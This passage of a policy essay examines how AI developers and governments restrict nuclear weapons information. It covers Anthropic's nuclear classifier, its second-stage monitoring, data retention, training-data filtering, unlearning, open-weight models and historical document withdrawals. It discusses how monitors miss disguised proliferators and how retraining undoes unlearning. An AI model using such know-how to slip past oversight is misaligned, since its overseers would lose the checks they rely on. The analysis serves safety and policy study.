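The way Anthropic refined the classifier is another reason for caution about its test results. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Anthropic does not say whether it held back fresh prompts for the final test. If it did not, the scores are probably somewhat inflated, since a classifier usually does better on examples that its makers used to adjust it.

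### What the test results imply

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, labelled the other 5.2% benign, and flagged none of the benign prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios first reported the misses as harmless conversations labelled harmful, then corrected its story. Its mistake implied that the classifier put innocent people under suspicion, when the actual errors would let a proliferator carry on.

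Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but its percentages are enough to work out the proportions. (This calculation and the ones that follow are not Anthropic's.) The only errors were the concerning prompts that the classifier missed. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning:

0.052 × c = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

c = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test set was therefore concerning. A set of 300 prompts would have about 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

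The classifier's perfect score on 81 benign prompts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3.6%. If it wrongly flagged a proportion p of all benign conversations, its chance of getting 81 right in a row would be (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%. Anthropic takes the score as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 81 prompts are too few to support that conclusion. The detection rate is based on more prompts, and a similar calculation puts it between about 91% and 97%.

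The headline figure of 96% accuracy is the least informative of the three, because it depends on the mix of concerning and benign prompts. A classifier that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73% on this test. On real traffic, which is nearly all benign, a classifier that never flagged anything would be almost 100% accurate.

### Rare conversations and false alarms

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but hardly any real conversations are. Anthropic says nuclear conversations of any kind are rare on Claude, and presumably very few of the people having them are seeking a nuclear weapon.

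Suppose 100 out of a million nuclear-related conversations are concerning. This number is an illustration, since Anthropic has not published a real one. At the detection rate from the test, the classifier would find about 95 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,900.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of flags that are right |
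|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | about 36,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

A classifier that is right about 99% of benign conversations would thus produce more than 100 false alarms for every true one. Doctors meet the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. In general, if a share r of conversations is concerning, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, the share of flags that are right is:

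dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

Better detection would hardly change this, since even a perfect detector would add only five more true alarms. The false-positive rate matters much more, and the test measured it least well. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one benign conversation in 10,000. To demonstrate a rate that low, Anthropic would need to test more than 30,000 benign prompts without a single false flag.

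The result does not depend much on the guess of 100. If 1,000 of the million conversations were concerning, more than 90% of flags would still be wrong at a 1% false-positive rate.

The classifier would still be useful. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would flag about 10,000 of a million conversations, and concerning ones would be more than 90 times as common among those as in the original million. But a person or another system would have to sort through the flagged conversations.

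### The second stage

Anthropic does part of that sorting with a method called hierarchical summarisation, which it developed to monitor a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. A single action can be impossible to judge, because somebody who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or defrauding advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

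*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the method, which has two steps. First, a language model summarises each interaction in at most a few hundred words, including what the user seemed to want. Then a model summarises these summaries, usually hundreds from one user, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. If a human reviewer reads this second summary and agrees that something looks wrong, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

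This second stage was soon needed. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, the nuclear classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Processing several flagged conversations together gave the summariser enough context to correctly identify them as harmless.

Anthropic presents this as an example of two tools working well together, which seems fair. It also shows that the true false-positive rate is above zero. False alarms may also come in bursts, because one news story can prompt many people to start similar conversations at once. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that real conversations are often ambiguous.

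A good second stage could largely solve the problem of rarity. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, human reviewers would receive about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones, instead of 10,000 and 95. Anthropic has not published the real rates for nuclear conversations. In the computer-use work, reviewers found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. But an accurate summary can still get the wrong harm label, and the nuclear cases may be harder to judge because the reviewers are not weapons experts.

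Sumers and colleagues report that the summariser also flagged dangers its instructions did not specifically cover, such as attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. This ability could help make up for gaps in the NNSA's indicators, but only in conversations the summariser is given. Anthropic describes it as reviewing conversations that the nuclear classifier has already flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot recover conversations the classifier missed.

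### Catching people who are trying

Anthropic reports one test of the classifier in real use. Its red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers could not have shaped their prompts to suit the classifier. But they were not trying to evade it either, and Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent. A serious proliferator would presumably try to pass for a student or an engineer, and Anthropic gives no detection rate for people who do that.

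The share of concerning conversations the classifier flags depends on how much traffic it monitors as well as how accurate it is. In August 2025 the classifier was experimental and monitored only part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic did not say how much. If it monitored a random 10%, it had a little over a 9% chance of flagging any one concerning conversation.

That is less of a weakness than it sounds, because a weapons programme needs help for months or years. If somebody had 20 concerning conversations, the chance of at least one flag would be about 86%:

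1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.948)^20 ≈ 0.86

This assumes the classifier's misses are independent, which is too generous. Someone who gets past the classifier once will probably ask in a similar way again.

Gaps in coverage can also be accidental or long-lasting. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models disclosed that contractors' conversations had gone without bioweapon filters for eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters concerned biology, not nuclear weapons, but any classifier's accuracy figures apply only to the conversations it screens.

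### What a flag leads to

Accounts differ on what happens when the nuclear classifier flags a conversation. In *NNSA teams up with AI company*, Salem (2025) wrote for ExchangeMonitor that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations, including ones that might help someone build a dirty bomb. Anthropic says the classifier is part of its system for identifying misuse, but does not say that a flag stops Claude from answering. A classifier that works in real time could be used either to block conversations or to monitor them.

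In the computer-use work, reviewers who confirmed a violation could issue a warning or a ban. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, but none of these headline examples involved nuclear misuse.

False positives affect innocent users much more when a flag blocks the answer. In the example of a million conversations, a 1% false-positive rate means the classifier flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Most of those users will never notice if the classifier only monitors, but blocking would cut off all of those conversations, many of them probably with people who have a professional reason to ask. Anthropic gives the example of a system so cautious that it refuses to help with nuclear engineering coursework. An engineer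 at a reactor company might lose an afternoon's work, or switch to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

Journalists are harder to accommodate because their questions can resemble a proliferator's. Howard Morland wanted to know how a hydrogen bomb works so that the public could debate it, and his questions would very likely have triggered any sensible classifier. The Middle East episode suggests that even ordinary questions about current affairs can trigger one.

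According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's cybersecurity classifiers will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Anthropic offers a less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted people and organisations. It has a verification programme for life scientists and was planning another to open cyber access. A similar programme could suit nuclear engineers, whose employers can vouch for them, but it would help freelance journalists and curious students less.

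The case for blocking is also weaker for nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, at least if fissile material is the main barrier. An attacker can use working code at once, whereas a proliferator who gets a useful answer still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Monitoring then seems the better default, since a human reviewer has time to investigate a flag before the answer could do much damage. Blocking makes more sense for the rare answer that would be dangerous no matter who received it.

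### What happens to the conversation

A false flag can affect a user's privacy even if they never notice it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that, on consumer plans, the company normally removes deleted conversations from its storage within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification score for up to seven. The page does not say whether these periods still apply if a second stage or a human reviewer decides that the flag was wrong.

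Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out, according to a privacy policy clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The stated purposes include getting better at detecting harmful content. This is useful for a classifier that started with only synthetic examples, but conversations flagged by mistake may also be used to train its successor without the users' consent.

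Business customers have different terms, and some had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, so the company has to store requests long enough to analyse them together. By default no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can in controlled circumstances, such as after a flag. The system logs each access, and the reviewers cannot alter the log.

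Anthropic later offered eligible customers a temporary return to zero retention for their internal business use of some of these models. Its real-time classifiers still check that traffic, but the second stage of the nuclear system depends on comparing conversations, and it would presumably have little to compare if none were stored. Zero retention could therefore leave more false alarms uncorrected and make a patient proliferator inside a company harder to notice.

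The synthetic prompts kept users' conversations away from the NNSA while it and Anthropic built the classifier. Anthropic does not say in its account what happens after the classifier correctly flags a conversation, including whether the company would tell the NNSA or the police about the user. Keeping a flagged chat for two years could conflict with the rules on Restricted Data.

### Other companies and later results

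Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for any developer willing to work with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

There is little public sign that other AI companies have built similar classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 research update lists classifiers that flag keywords among several safeguards developers could use against nuclear security risks, and links to Anthropic's work. It does not report that any other member had built one. The only news item on the Forum's page about its nuclear work is the Axios story from August 2025. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) still includes nuclear threats among its misuse risks, but a company can assess those without using the NNSA's indicators.

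Companies may have adopted the method quietly, since the Forum is cautious about publishing on this subject. They may also have found it harder than the spokesperson suggested. Anthropic could build its classifier because it had already spent a year working with the NNSA. A company without that relationship would first have to ask the NNSA for the list, and if its managers think fissile material is the real barrier, they may see little reason to ask.

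*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that restraint by AI companies is still ad hoc. It proposes a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The paper followed an April 2026 meeting in California of more than 100 experts, including people from the AI industry and the national laboratories. Such a forum could spread the classifier to companies without their own NNSA partnership, but some members would need security clearances to judge whether the indicators were still up to date.

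In August 2025 Anthropic said that the classifier was performing well on real traffic, but gave no detection rate, false-positive rate or number of flags. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has no nuclear section and doesn't include these figures either. Anthropic could resolve most of the uncertainty about false alarms, without revealing any indicators, by publishing the proportion of nuclear flags that reviewers upheld.

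## Keeping information out of models and out of the public record

A classifier can act only after somebody has asked a question, and only on servers that the company controls. Before then, a developer can try to keep sensitive information out of a model, and a government can withdraw it from the public sources that people and models learn from.

### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes a huge collection of text, much of it copied from the web. Filtering means deleting unwanted documents from that collection before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on biology. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

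Researchers wanted models that knew little about weapons-related biology but were otherwise normal. A language model first compiled a list of warning terms from about 24,000 scientific documents, and a simple search checked every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents passed this search. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, selected which of the rest to delete. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing used for training.

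The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and deleted everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did no better than guessing on one of two tests of weapons-related biology.

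Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology text. That is more than ten times what the alternatives withstood, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge it is modest in absolute terms, since the retraining took about 17 hours on two chips. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. Their own biology text came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its documents and test questions, an amount that might stop an amateur but would be trivial for a government.

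Filtering was much less effective when the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about it well, so a model with web search could presumably look up what it had never learned. Adding a second safeguard after training largely prevented models from using the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if its user could have run the same search. That is less reassuring for nuclear weapons, where much of the help might consist of finding scattered sources and combining them.

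The experiment covered only biology, and nobody should read its results as a measurement of how well filtering would work on nuclear knowledge.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove a particular body of knowledge from a model that has already been trained, which filtering can't do. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed it mainly for models that companies keep on their own servers. The public would get the version with the knowledge removed, and approved researchers could use the original.

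Knowledge removed by unlearning tends to come back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which retraining recovered more than 88% of the supposedly unlearned knowledge. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cites the conclusion that existing methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it, and are about as fragile as ordinary safety training. Newer methods do better. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (September 2026) reports more resistance to retraining with almost no loss of general ability. But it is too early to rely on this method, because several earlier ones looked sound until someone tried harder to undo them.

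### Why nuclear knowledge is missing from the benchmarks

Both methods need examples of what to remove and a test of whether the removal worked. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, researchers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), built by Li and colleagues. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions but, despite its name, no nuclear section. Amazon used the biology and chemistry sections to assess its Nova Premier model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) has a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but all four automated tests listed there are about biology or chemistry.

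*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a public benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, puts models through 151 policy scenarios to see, for example, how readily they recommend nuclear threats. It does not test whether a model can teach someone to build a nuclear weapon, and a model that gives excellent advice on arms control could still be able to.

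Secrecy law probably explains most of the gap. Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge closely related to something dangerous, then removed anything sensitive or export-controlled. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. A nuclear version would need reviewers with security clearances, and good questions would hint at the secrets, as they would in any unclassified substitute for a classified test.

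This hinders filtering as well as testing. O'Brien and colleagues compiled their warning terms from documents that the WMDP project had collected, and no comparable public collection is available for nuclear topics. The weapons laboratories could build a filter and lend it to AI companies, but anyone who stole it could run it over the open literature and see which documents the laboratories worry about.

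### Why nuclear physics is hard to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Some nuclear knowledge is like this, such as an unusual experimental result that appears in only a few reports. But the Nth Country physicists started with an ordinary physics education, and the same physics underlies power reactors, cancer treatment and the study of stars. Filtering it out would make a model bad at physics and probably at much of engineering. Congress faced a similar problem in 1946, when it could not separate basic science from weapons know-how.

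If general physics stays in the training data, a capable model may still work out some of what the filter removed. The small models in the biology experiment were poor at this kind of reasoning, but the best models of 2026 are far better at it. Filtering would therefore probably protect less in a subject that depends on derivation than the biology results suggest.

Even spotting suspicious documents, the easier job, would be harder for nuclear topics than for biology. In the final stage of the biology training, the search flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier marked only 4.96% for deletion, clearing nearly half of those flagged. Nuclear vocabulary also appears in newspapers, history books, energy policy and hospital leaflets, so a nuclear filter would have to rely heavily on its classifier, and people without clearances could not properly check the classifier's mistakes.

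The Frontier Model Forum finds it harder to identify knowledge that is harmful on its own in nuclear site security than in biology or chemistry. It lists removing information from models as a possible safeguard but says it is not yet clear how well filtering works. It also suggests limiting what sensitive information is public. That would affect every developer's models, even if the developer refuses to filter.

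### Three attempts to withdraw documents

The US government removed nuclear information from the public record before language models existed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed its website on 11 October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, to look for material that might help terrorists. Its chairman, Richard Meserve (2001), told a protesting campaign group that the site had returned within about a week and that more than 125,000 documents were public again. Route Fifty's *NRC yanks online docket amid terror concerns* (2004) reports that the NRC removed more than 1,000 documents.

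The removal was patchy. Watchdog groups complained that some of the withheld information was still available on the NRC's document system, according to Cameron (2002), an NRC lawyer. Meanwhile, people living near a nuclear plant could not see its emergency plan or get a clear answer about where their children would go in an accident.

In October 2004, after television reports about what remained online, the NRC suspended its whole electronic library because, it said, it had no immediate way to block only the suspect documents. According to Nextgov's *NRC library goes off-line* (2004), reviewers now had to withhold anything that could conceivably be useful to a terrorist. That standard has no obvious limit, and the agency soon began withholding every document that plant owners sent it about fire protection and emergency planning. According to Lochbaum's *NRC Restores Public Access to Information*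 (2015), his organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, discovered the policy only in 2014. He thinks the documents probably contained nothing useful to a saboteur. He was campaigning against the policy, but the commissioners voted unanimously in 2015 to restore access to many of the records. It is impossible to tell whether the secrecy ever hindered an attacker, but the public clearly lost a decade of information about fire safety.

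The second case began in March 2006, when the Bush administration, under pressure from Republicans in Congress, started posting documents captured in Iraq online. The documents ran to millions of pages, mostly in Arabic, and the intelligence director warned that nobody knew exactly what was in them. UN inspectors complained in April about a paper on chemical weapons, and officials removed it. Nuclear documents began to appear in September. Broad (2006) reported in *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* that scientists at Livermore objected in October and that the government took down two papers. It closed the site in early November, only after *The New York Times* asked about it. An NNSA official told Broad that, as far as he knew, his agency had reviewed none of the documents.

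Experts disagreed about the damage. Some told the *Times* that about a dozen of the documents amounted to a basic guide to building a bomb. A senior official quoted in CBS News' *U.S. Reportedly Put Key Nuke Data Online* said they would help "only if you already have a car". Closing the site stopped new downloads but didn't remove the copies people had made over the previous two months. Anyone who had saved the archive could also learn from the publicity that parts of it were worth reading.

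In May 2009 the Government Printing Office published a 266-page list of American civilian nuclear sites, which officials had drafted for the IAEA. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) traces the mistake through a series of offices. The pages carried an IAEA marking that had no legal force in the United States. A clerk in the House of Representatives was worried enough to lock the document in a safe while she asked whether she could publish it. She sent it to the printers after several people told her it was unclassified.

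The printing office recalled the paper copies, and by December it had about 670 of more than 900 in a safe. But the Federation of American Scientists had posted an electronic copy before the official one came down, and Computerworld reported that others were available through WikiLeaks. GAO still found the list on several websites in October, and the State Department got at least one of them to remove it.

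Officials told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security, though their agencies had not formally assessed it. Most of the nuclear information was already public, but the officials considered the list sensitive because it put everything in one place. That argument was stronger in 2009, when somebody would have had to compile such a list by hand. If a model can now do much of the compiling, withdrawing the list protects less, and a government would have to consider the scattered sources too.

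### Models that anyone can download

Once somebody downloads a model, the developer cannot see their conversations or ban them, and the user can remove any separate classifier that came with the weights. The effects of filtering the training data remain in the downloaded model, which is filtering's main attraction here, but only if the developer chose to do it.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to match the leading open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores sooner with private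 models.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average for 2026 at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, reports a wider gap in that field. Nobody has published a figure for nuclear weapons knowledge. That gap could differ a lot from the average, especially if some developers filter their data and others don't.

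Governments could try to stop open-weight releases, but the leading open model is Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also says that the US government debated a ban on open weights this year and decided against it.

### Whether the delay is worth having

Waiting 93 days for an open model as good as today's best closed one would lengthen a five-year weapons programme by only about 5%, and would not delay it at all if it was waiting for fissile material anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* took a similar view of the captured papers, noting that the basics of building a bomb had long been public and that North Korea and Iran were making progress with or without the papers. It also warned that each such scare encourages officials to withhold more unclassified information.

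The federation still agreed that governments should protect sensitive weapons data, and it does not publish detailed blueprints itself, even though some are in the public domain. Making information harder to find can stop people who give up easily or would not recognise it if they saw it. Delay also gives other governments time to respond, as Dennis argued about tacit knowledge. If filtering forced a small group to collect specialist text and retrain a model, the work might take more than three months and cost money. But this works only while every good open model is filtered, because the group could use any unfiltered one instead.

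Within months, downloadable models will probably be able to help a weapons programme as much as today's best closed model can, so testing the closed model gives governments some warning. But if testing moves at the pace of the NNSA's pilot with Anthropic, an equivalent open model could be released before the tests are finished.

Restriction can delay the spread of information for much longer if the information has never been public. Reviewers have kept the Nth Country bibliography secret for nearly sixty years, so AI companies cannot train models on it. A model might still compile a similar list from the same public sources, but without a record of which ones the physicists had found useful.

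## Deciding which information to restrict

Filtering training data, flagging conversations and withdrawing documents all require first deciding which information is worth restricting. The US government first faced this decision about nuclear weapons in 1944, when the Manhattan Project's leaders began planning what to tell the public after using the bomb.

### The Smyth Report

Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department, wrote an official history of the Manhattan Project at the government's request. The War Department released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and it became known as the Smyth Report.

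People who wanted openness and people who wanted secrecy both supported publishing the Smyth Report. Wellerstein (2017) calls their reasons the "scientists' argument" and the "military argument". The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought citizens needed some basic facts to make sensible decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worried that small leaks would gradually destroy secrecy unless the 500,000 or so people who had worked on the project knew clearly what they could say. They could talk about anything in the report, but risked prosecution under the Espionage Act if they went beyond it.

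Smyth wrote full drafts and then cut them to fit security rules drawn up in the spring of 1945. He could publish only information that was already known, fairly obvious or of no real use in producing a bomb. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a letter from Smyth to Oppenheimer that gives Groves's reason for leaving out much of the chemistry and metallurgy. Groves's reason was that the average scientist could not do this work without supplies he had no way of getting. Presumably he meant that ordinary scientists would lose little from the omission, while a foreign government with the supplies might gain a lot from publication. Smyth told Oppenheimer he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied".

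Critics at the time, including some in Britain, thought the Smyth Report would help the Soviet Union. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that other countries did learn from it but had to fill in the details themselves. Smyth argued in 1962, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, that the great disclosure was Hiroshima, which proved that an atomic bomb was possible. He noted that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb very quickly even though the United States had released no official information about one. He also doubted that Americans could have had their public debate over civilian control of atomic energy if they had known less.

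Smyth was judging his own report, and he accepted that nobody could estimate how much other countries had relied on American publications. But he makes a good case that the report's benefits were large and that it probably saved the Soviets little time, if any.

In November 1945 a committee under Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, began sorting the project's remaining secrets. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Department of Energy's scientific information office, the members doubted that concealing science could help national security for long. Their criteria favouring release, reprinted in *Security Classification of Information*, included whether outsiders already substantially knew the information and whether they could readily obtain it "by theory or minor experimentation". As AI models get better at physics, more information meets the second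 criterion.

### Five questions

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, names some of the problems that Smyth and Tolman faced. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. A blueprint is a data hazard, because its details are dangerous. Hiroshima created an idea hazard, because well-prepared scientists could do a lot with just the knowledge that a bomb worked. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that is already public. Bostrom argues that repeating public information can still do harm, because a person looking for ways to hurt others has many to search through, and a hint shortens the search.

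Bostrom deliberately leaves the benefits of information out of his catalogue, so it can identify a risk but can't settle whether to restrict anything. Five questions cover most of what that decision depends on:

1. Does the information ease a real bottleneck in getting a weapon?
2. What does an AI model add beyond a search engine?
3. How specific is the information?
4. Who loses if they cannot get it?
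5. Can restriction still work?

US officials already consider most of this when they decide whether new information is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists seven criteria, including the benefit of publication to public discussion, education and economic growth. But the criteria concern publishing information, not what a machine could do with information that is already public.

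The answers differ a good deal between five broad classes of information:

| Class | Eases a bottleneck? | What a model adds | Specific? | Who loses without it | Can restriction work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified weapons information | Sometimes, for those who have or can get material | Little, unless it can work out the answer | Usually very | Few people outside government | Yes, if nobody has published or derived it |
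| Unclassified but controlled technology | Often, for a state trying to make material | Explanation and troubleshooting | Varies | Exporters and their foreign partners | Partly, while companies keep it private |
| Public facts that become sensitive when combined | Mainly by saving time | A great deal | Not singly, but more so together | Everyone who uses the facts | Poorly at the source, better in a model's answers |
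| Security of particular facilities | Yes, for a thief or saboteur | Finding and joining scattered details | Very | Neighbours, journalists and safety campaigners | Yes, for details that are not yet public |
| General nuclear science, medicine, energy and policy | Hardly | Good teaching | No | Students, patients, voters and many others | No |

The entries for controlled technology are the most open to dispute. If the main barrier to building a weapon is obtaining fissile material, restricting information may do little to stop a terrorist group. But the same barrier is a reason to closely guard production technology from states that would have to make their own material.

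Leaks about a facility's security are unusual because the site can partly repair the damage by changing its guards, procedures and equipment, whereas the physics of a bomb can't be changed. The material argument also supports restriction most clearly for this class of information, because the guards protect the material.

An AI company can apply the five questions to most unclassified information by itself, but it would need outside advice on export controls and site security.

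### A student and a researcher

Suppose a student on a reactor engineering course asks a model why a power reactor stays stable as it heats up, then asks it to check her homework on how much electricity a tonne of fuel can produce. The model should help fully with both, because neither answer eases a bottleneck in making a weapon. Unlike a search engine, the model can find the mistake in her working, but this helps her learn general physics that is already in standard textbooks.

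Public descriptions of Anthropic's classifier disagree about how it treats nuclear energy, a topic that seems too easy to need a procedure. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gives conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the classifier can block, while Anthropic classes nuclear energy as benign. Semafor probably chose a bad example, but a student who read the article couldn't check whether that was so.

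If the student later asked how a named power station protects its fuel, her question would fall into a different class. The model could explain the general principles of nuclear security and leave out how that site is protected. It would not have to work out whether she was really a student, because the five questions are about the information rather than the person asking. This is a considerable advantage, since anyone can claim to be a student.

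An arms-control researcher who wants to know whether a country has declared all its plutonium is a harder case. She asks a model to gather inspection reports, official statements and published reactor operating records, and to check whether the totals agree. A classifier that reacted mainly to vocabulary would probably flag her request, which also involves combining information from different sources, something models do well.

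A model should help with questions about how much nuclear material a country has, because a national total doesn't reveal how to make the material or where to steal it. The US government presumes that the Department of Energy's total holdings are unclassified unless they reveal details of the weapons stockpile. Refusing would mainly hurt people trying to catch a government cheating, and the sources would still be public.

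Suppose she then asks which of two published accounts of a weapon is technically correct, because she wants to test an official's claim. Her motive is still good, but the answer would be specific, and a model that could answer reliably would provide expert judgment to anyone who asked. Her plutonium totals don't depend on the answer. The model should decline that question and keep helping with the rest of her work.

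### Combination

Classification officials have long argued over whether a collection of harmless facts can be secret. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist defends what he calls the keystone principle, that a secret cannot be divided completely into unclassified parts. He compares a secret to a picture cut into puzzle pieces. At least one key piece has to be secret too, or anyone could put the picture together. By this principle, a compilation of facts that really are all unclassified should also be unclassified.

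He supports this by arguing that releasing an unclassified fact does no damage by definition, so the total damage from releasing any number of them is also zero.

Some officials disagree and classify lists that are "substantially complete". Quist replies that nobody can say what this means. In his hypothetical example, the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, and he asks whether a list of 23, or of 499, would be classified.

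His practical objection is good, but his sum is flawed because it assumes that each fact does damage independently of the others. People worry about combining facts because they can be worth more together than separately. For example, either half of a telephone number is useless without the other.

Quist also makes an exception for compilations where someone has added expert judgement, for example by choosing what to include. That exception would cover the Nth Country bibliography and might cover Phillips's student paper. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the student paper even though Phillips had used only public information.

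The exception relies on the difference between copying out a list, which a clerk can do, and knowing what belongs on it, which takes an expert. AI models weaken that difference because they can do both for anyone. An official who follows Quist's principle would now have to look for a key piece of information that is still secret and protect it. If all the pieces are already public, the only remaining option is to restrict the model's answers.

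A developer therefore has to judge what the facts in a whole conversation reveal together, since each fact would pass a check on its own. This is harder than checking for forbidden facts, and it can't have a sharp boundary, for the same reason that Quist's opponents could not say how many silos were too many. The Frontier Model Forum reports substantial uncertainty about whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry is better placed to add such protections.

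### Disclosure by restriction

Restricting information can reveal that it matters. Most obviously, a proliferator could use a published list of forbidden topics as a guide to what to study. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may infer that the information is valuable and work harder to get it.

The Department of Energy forbids staff with clearances to comment on suspected secrets, because a comment could point others to them. *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) allows these staff to collect public books and articles about nuclear weapons, but the collection must not consist only of publications that contain classified information, since that would show a reader where to look. Even wiping a computer after somebody has read a leaked document may do harm by drawing attention to the document.

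The department also warns in its policy that "no comment" can confirm a secret. If an official answers nine questions and declines the tenth, the refusal suggests that the tenth touches on classified information. The department therefore advises staff to answer every question in a classified subject area by saying that they do not comment on this type of information.

An AI model that answers most nuclear questions and refuses a few has the same problem. Its refusals are less informative than an official's, because the model usually has no reliable information about what is secret and may refuse for irrelevant reasons. But if the refusals come from a classifier based on the NNSA's risk indicators, they reveal a little about what the NNSA's experts think is important, and a user can ask the model far more questions than any reporter could ask an official.

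Under the department's solution, an AI model would hide the sensitive points by refusing everything around them. The wider that area is, the more students and researchers it affects. A very precise classifier would affect fewer of them, but its refusals would reveal the boundary of the sensitive information more exactly. Quiet monitoring avoids this trade-off because the user sees no refusal. This is another reason to monitor rather than block most of the area, and to refuse only requests in a few broad categories that are widely known to be sensitive, such as weapon design.

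Partial disclosure has drawbacks too. In December 2026, after consulting the government on "what to disclose and when", Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption rattled markets. The announcement gave defenders a reason to hurry, but attackers also learned from it that there were weaknesses to find.

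### Accountability

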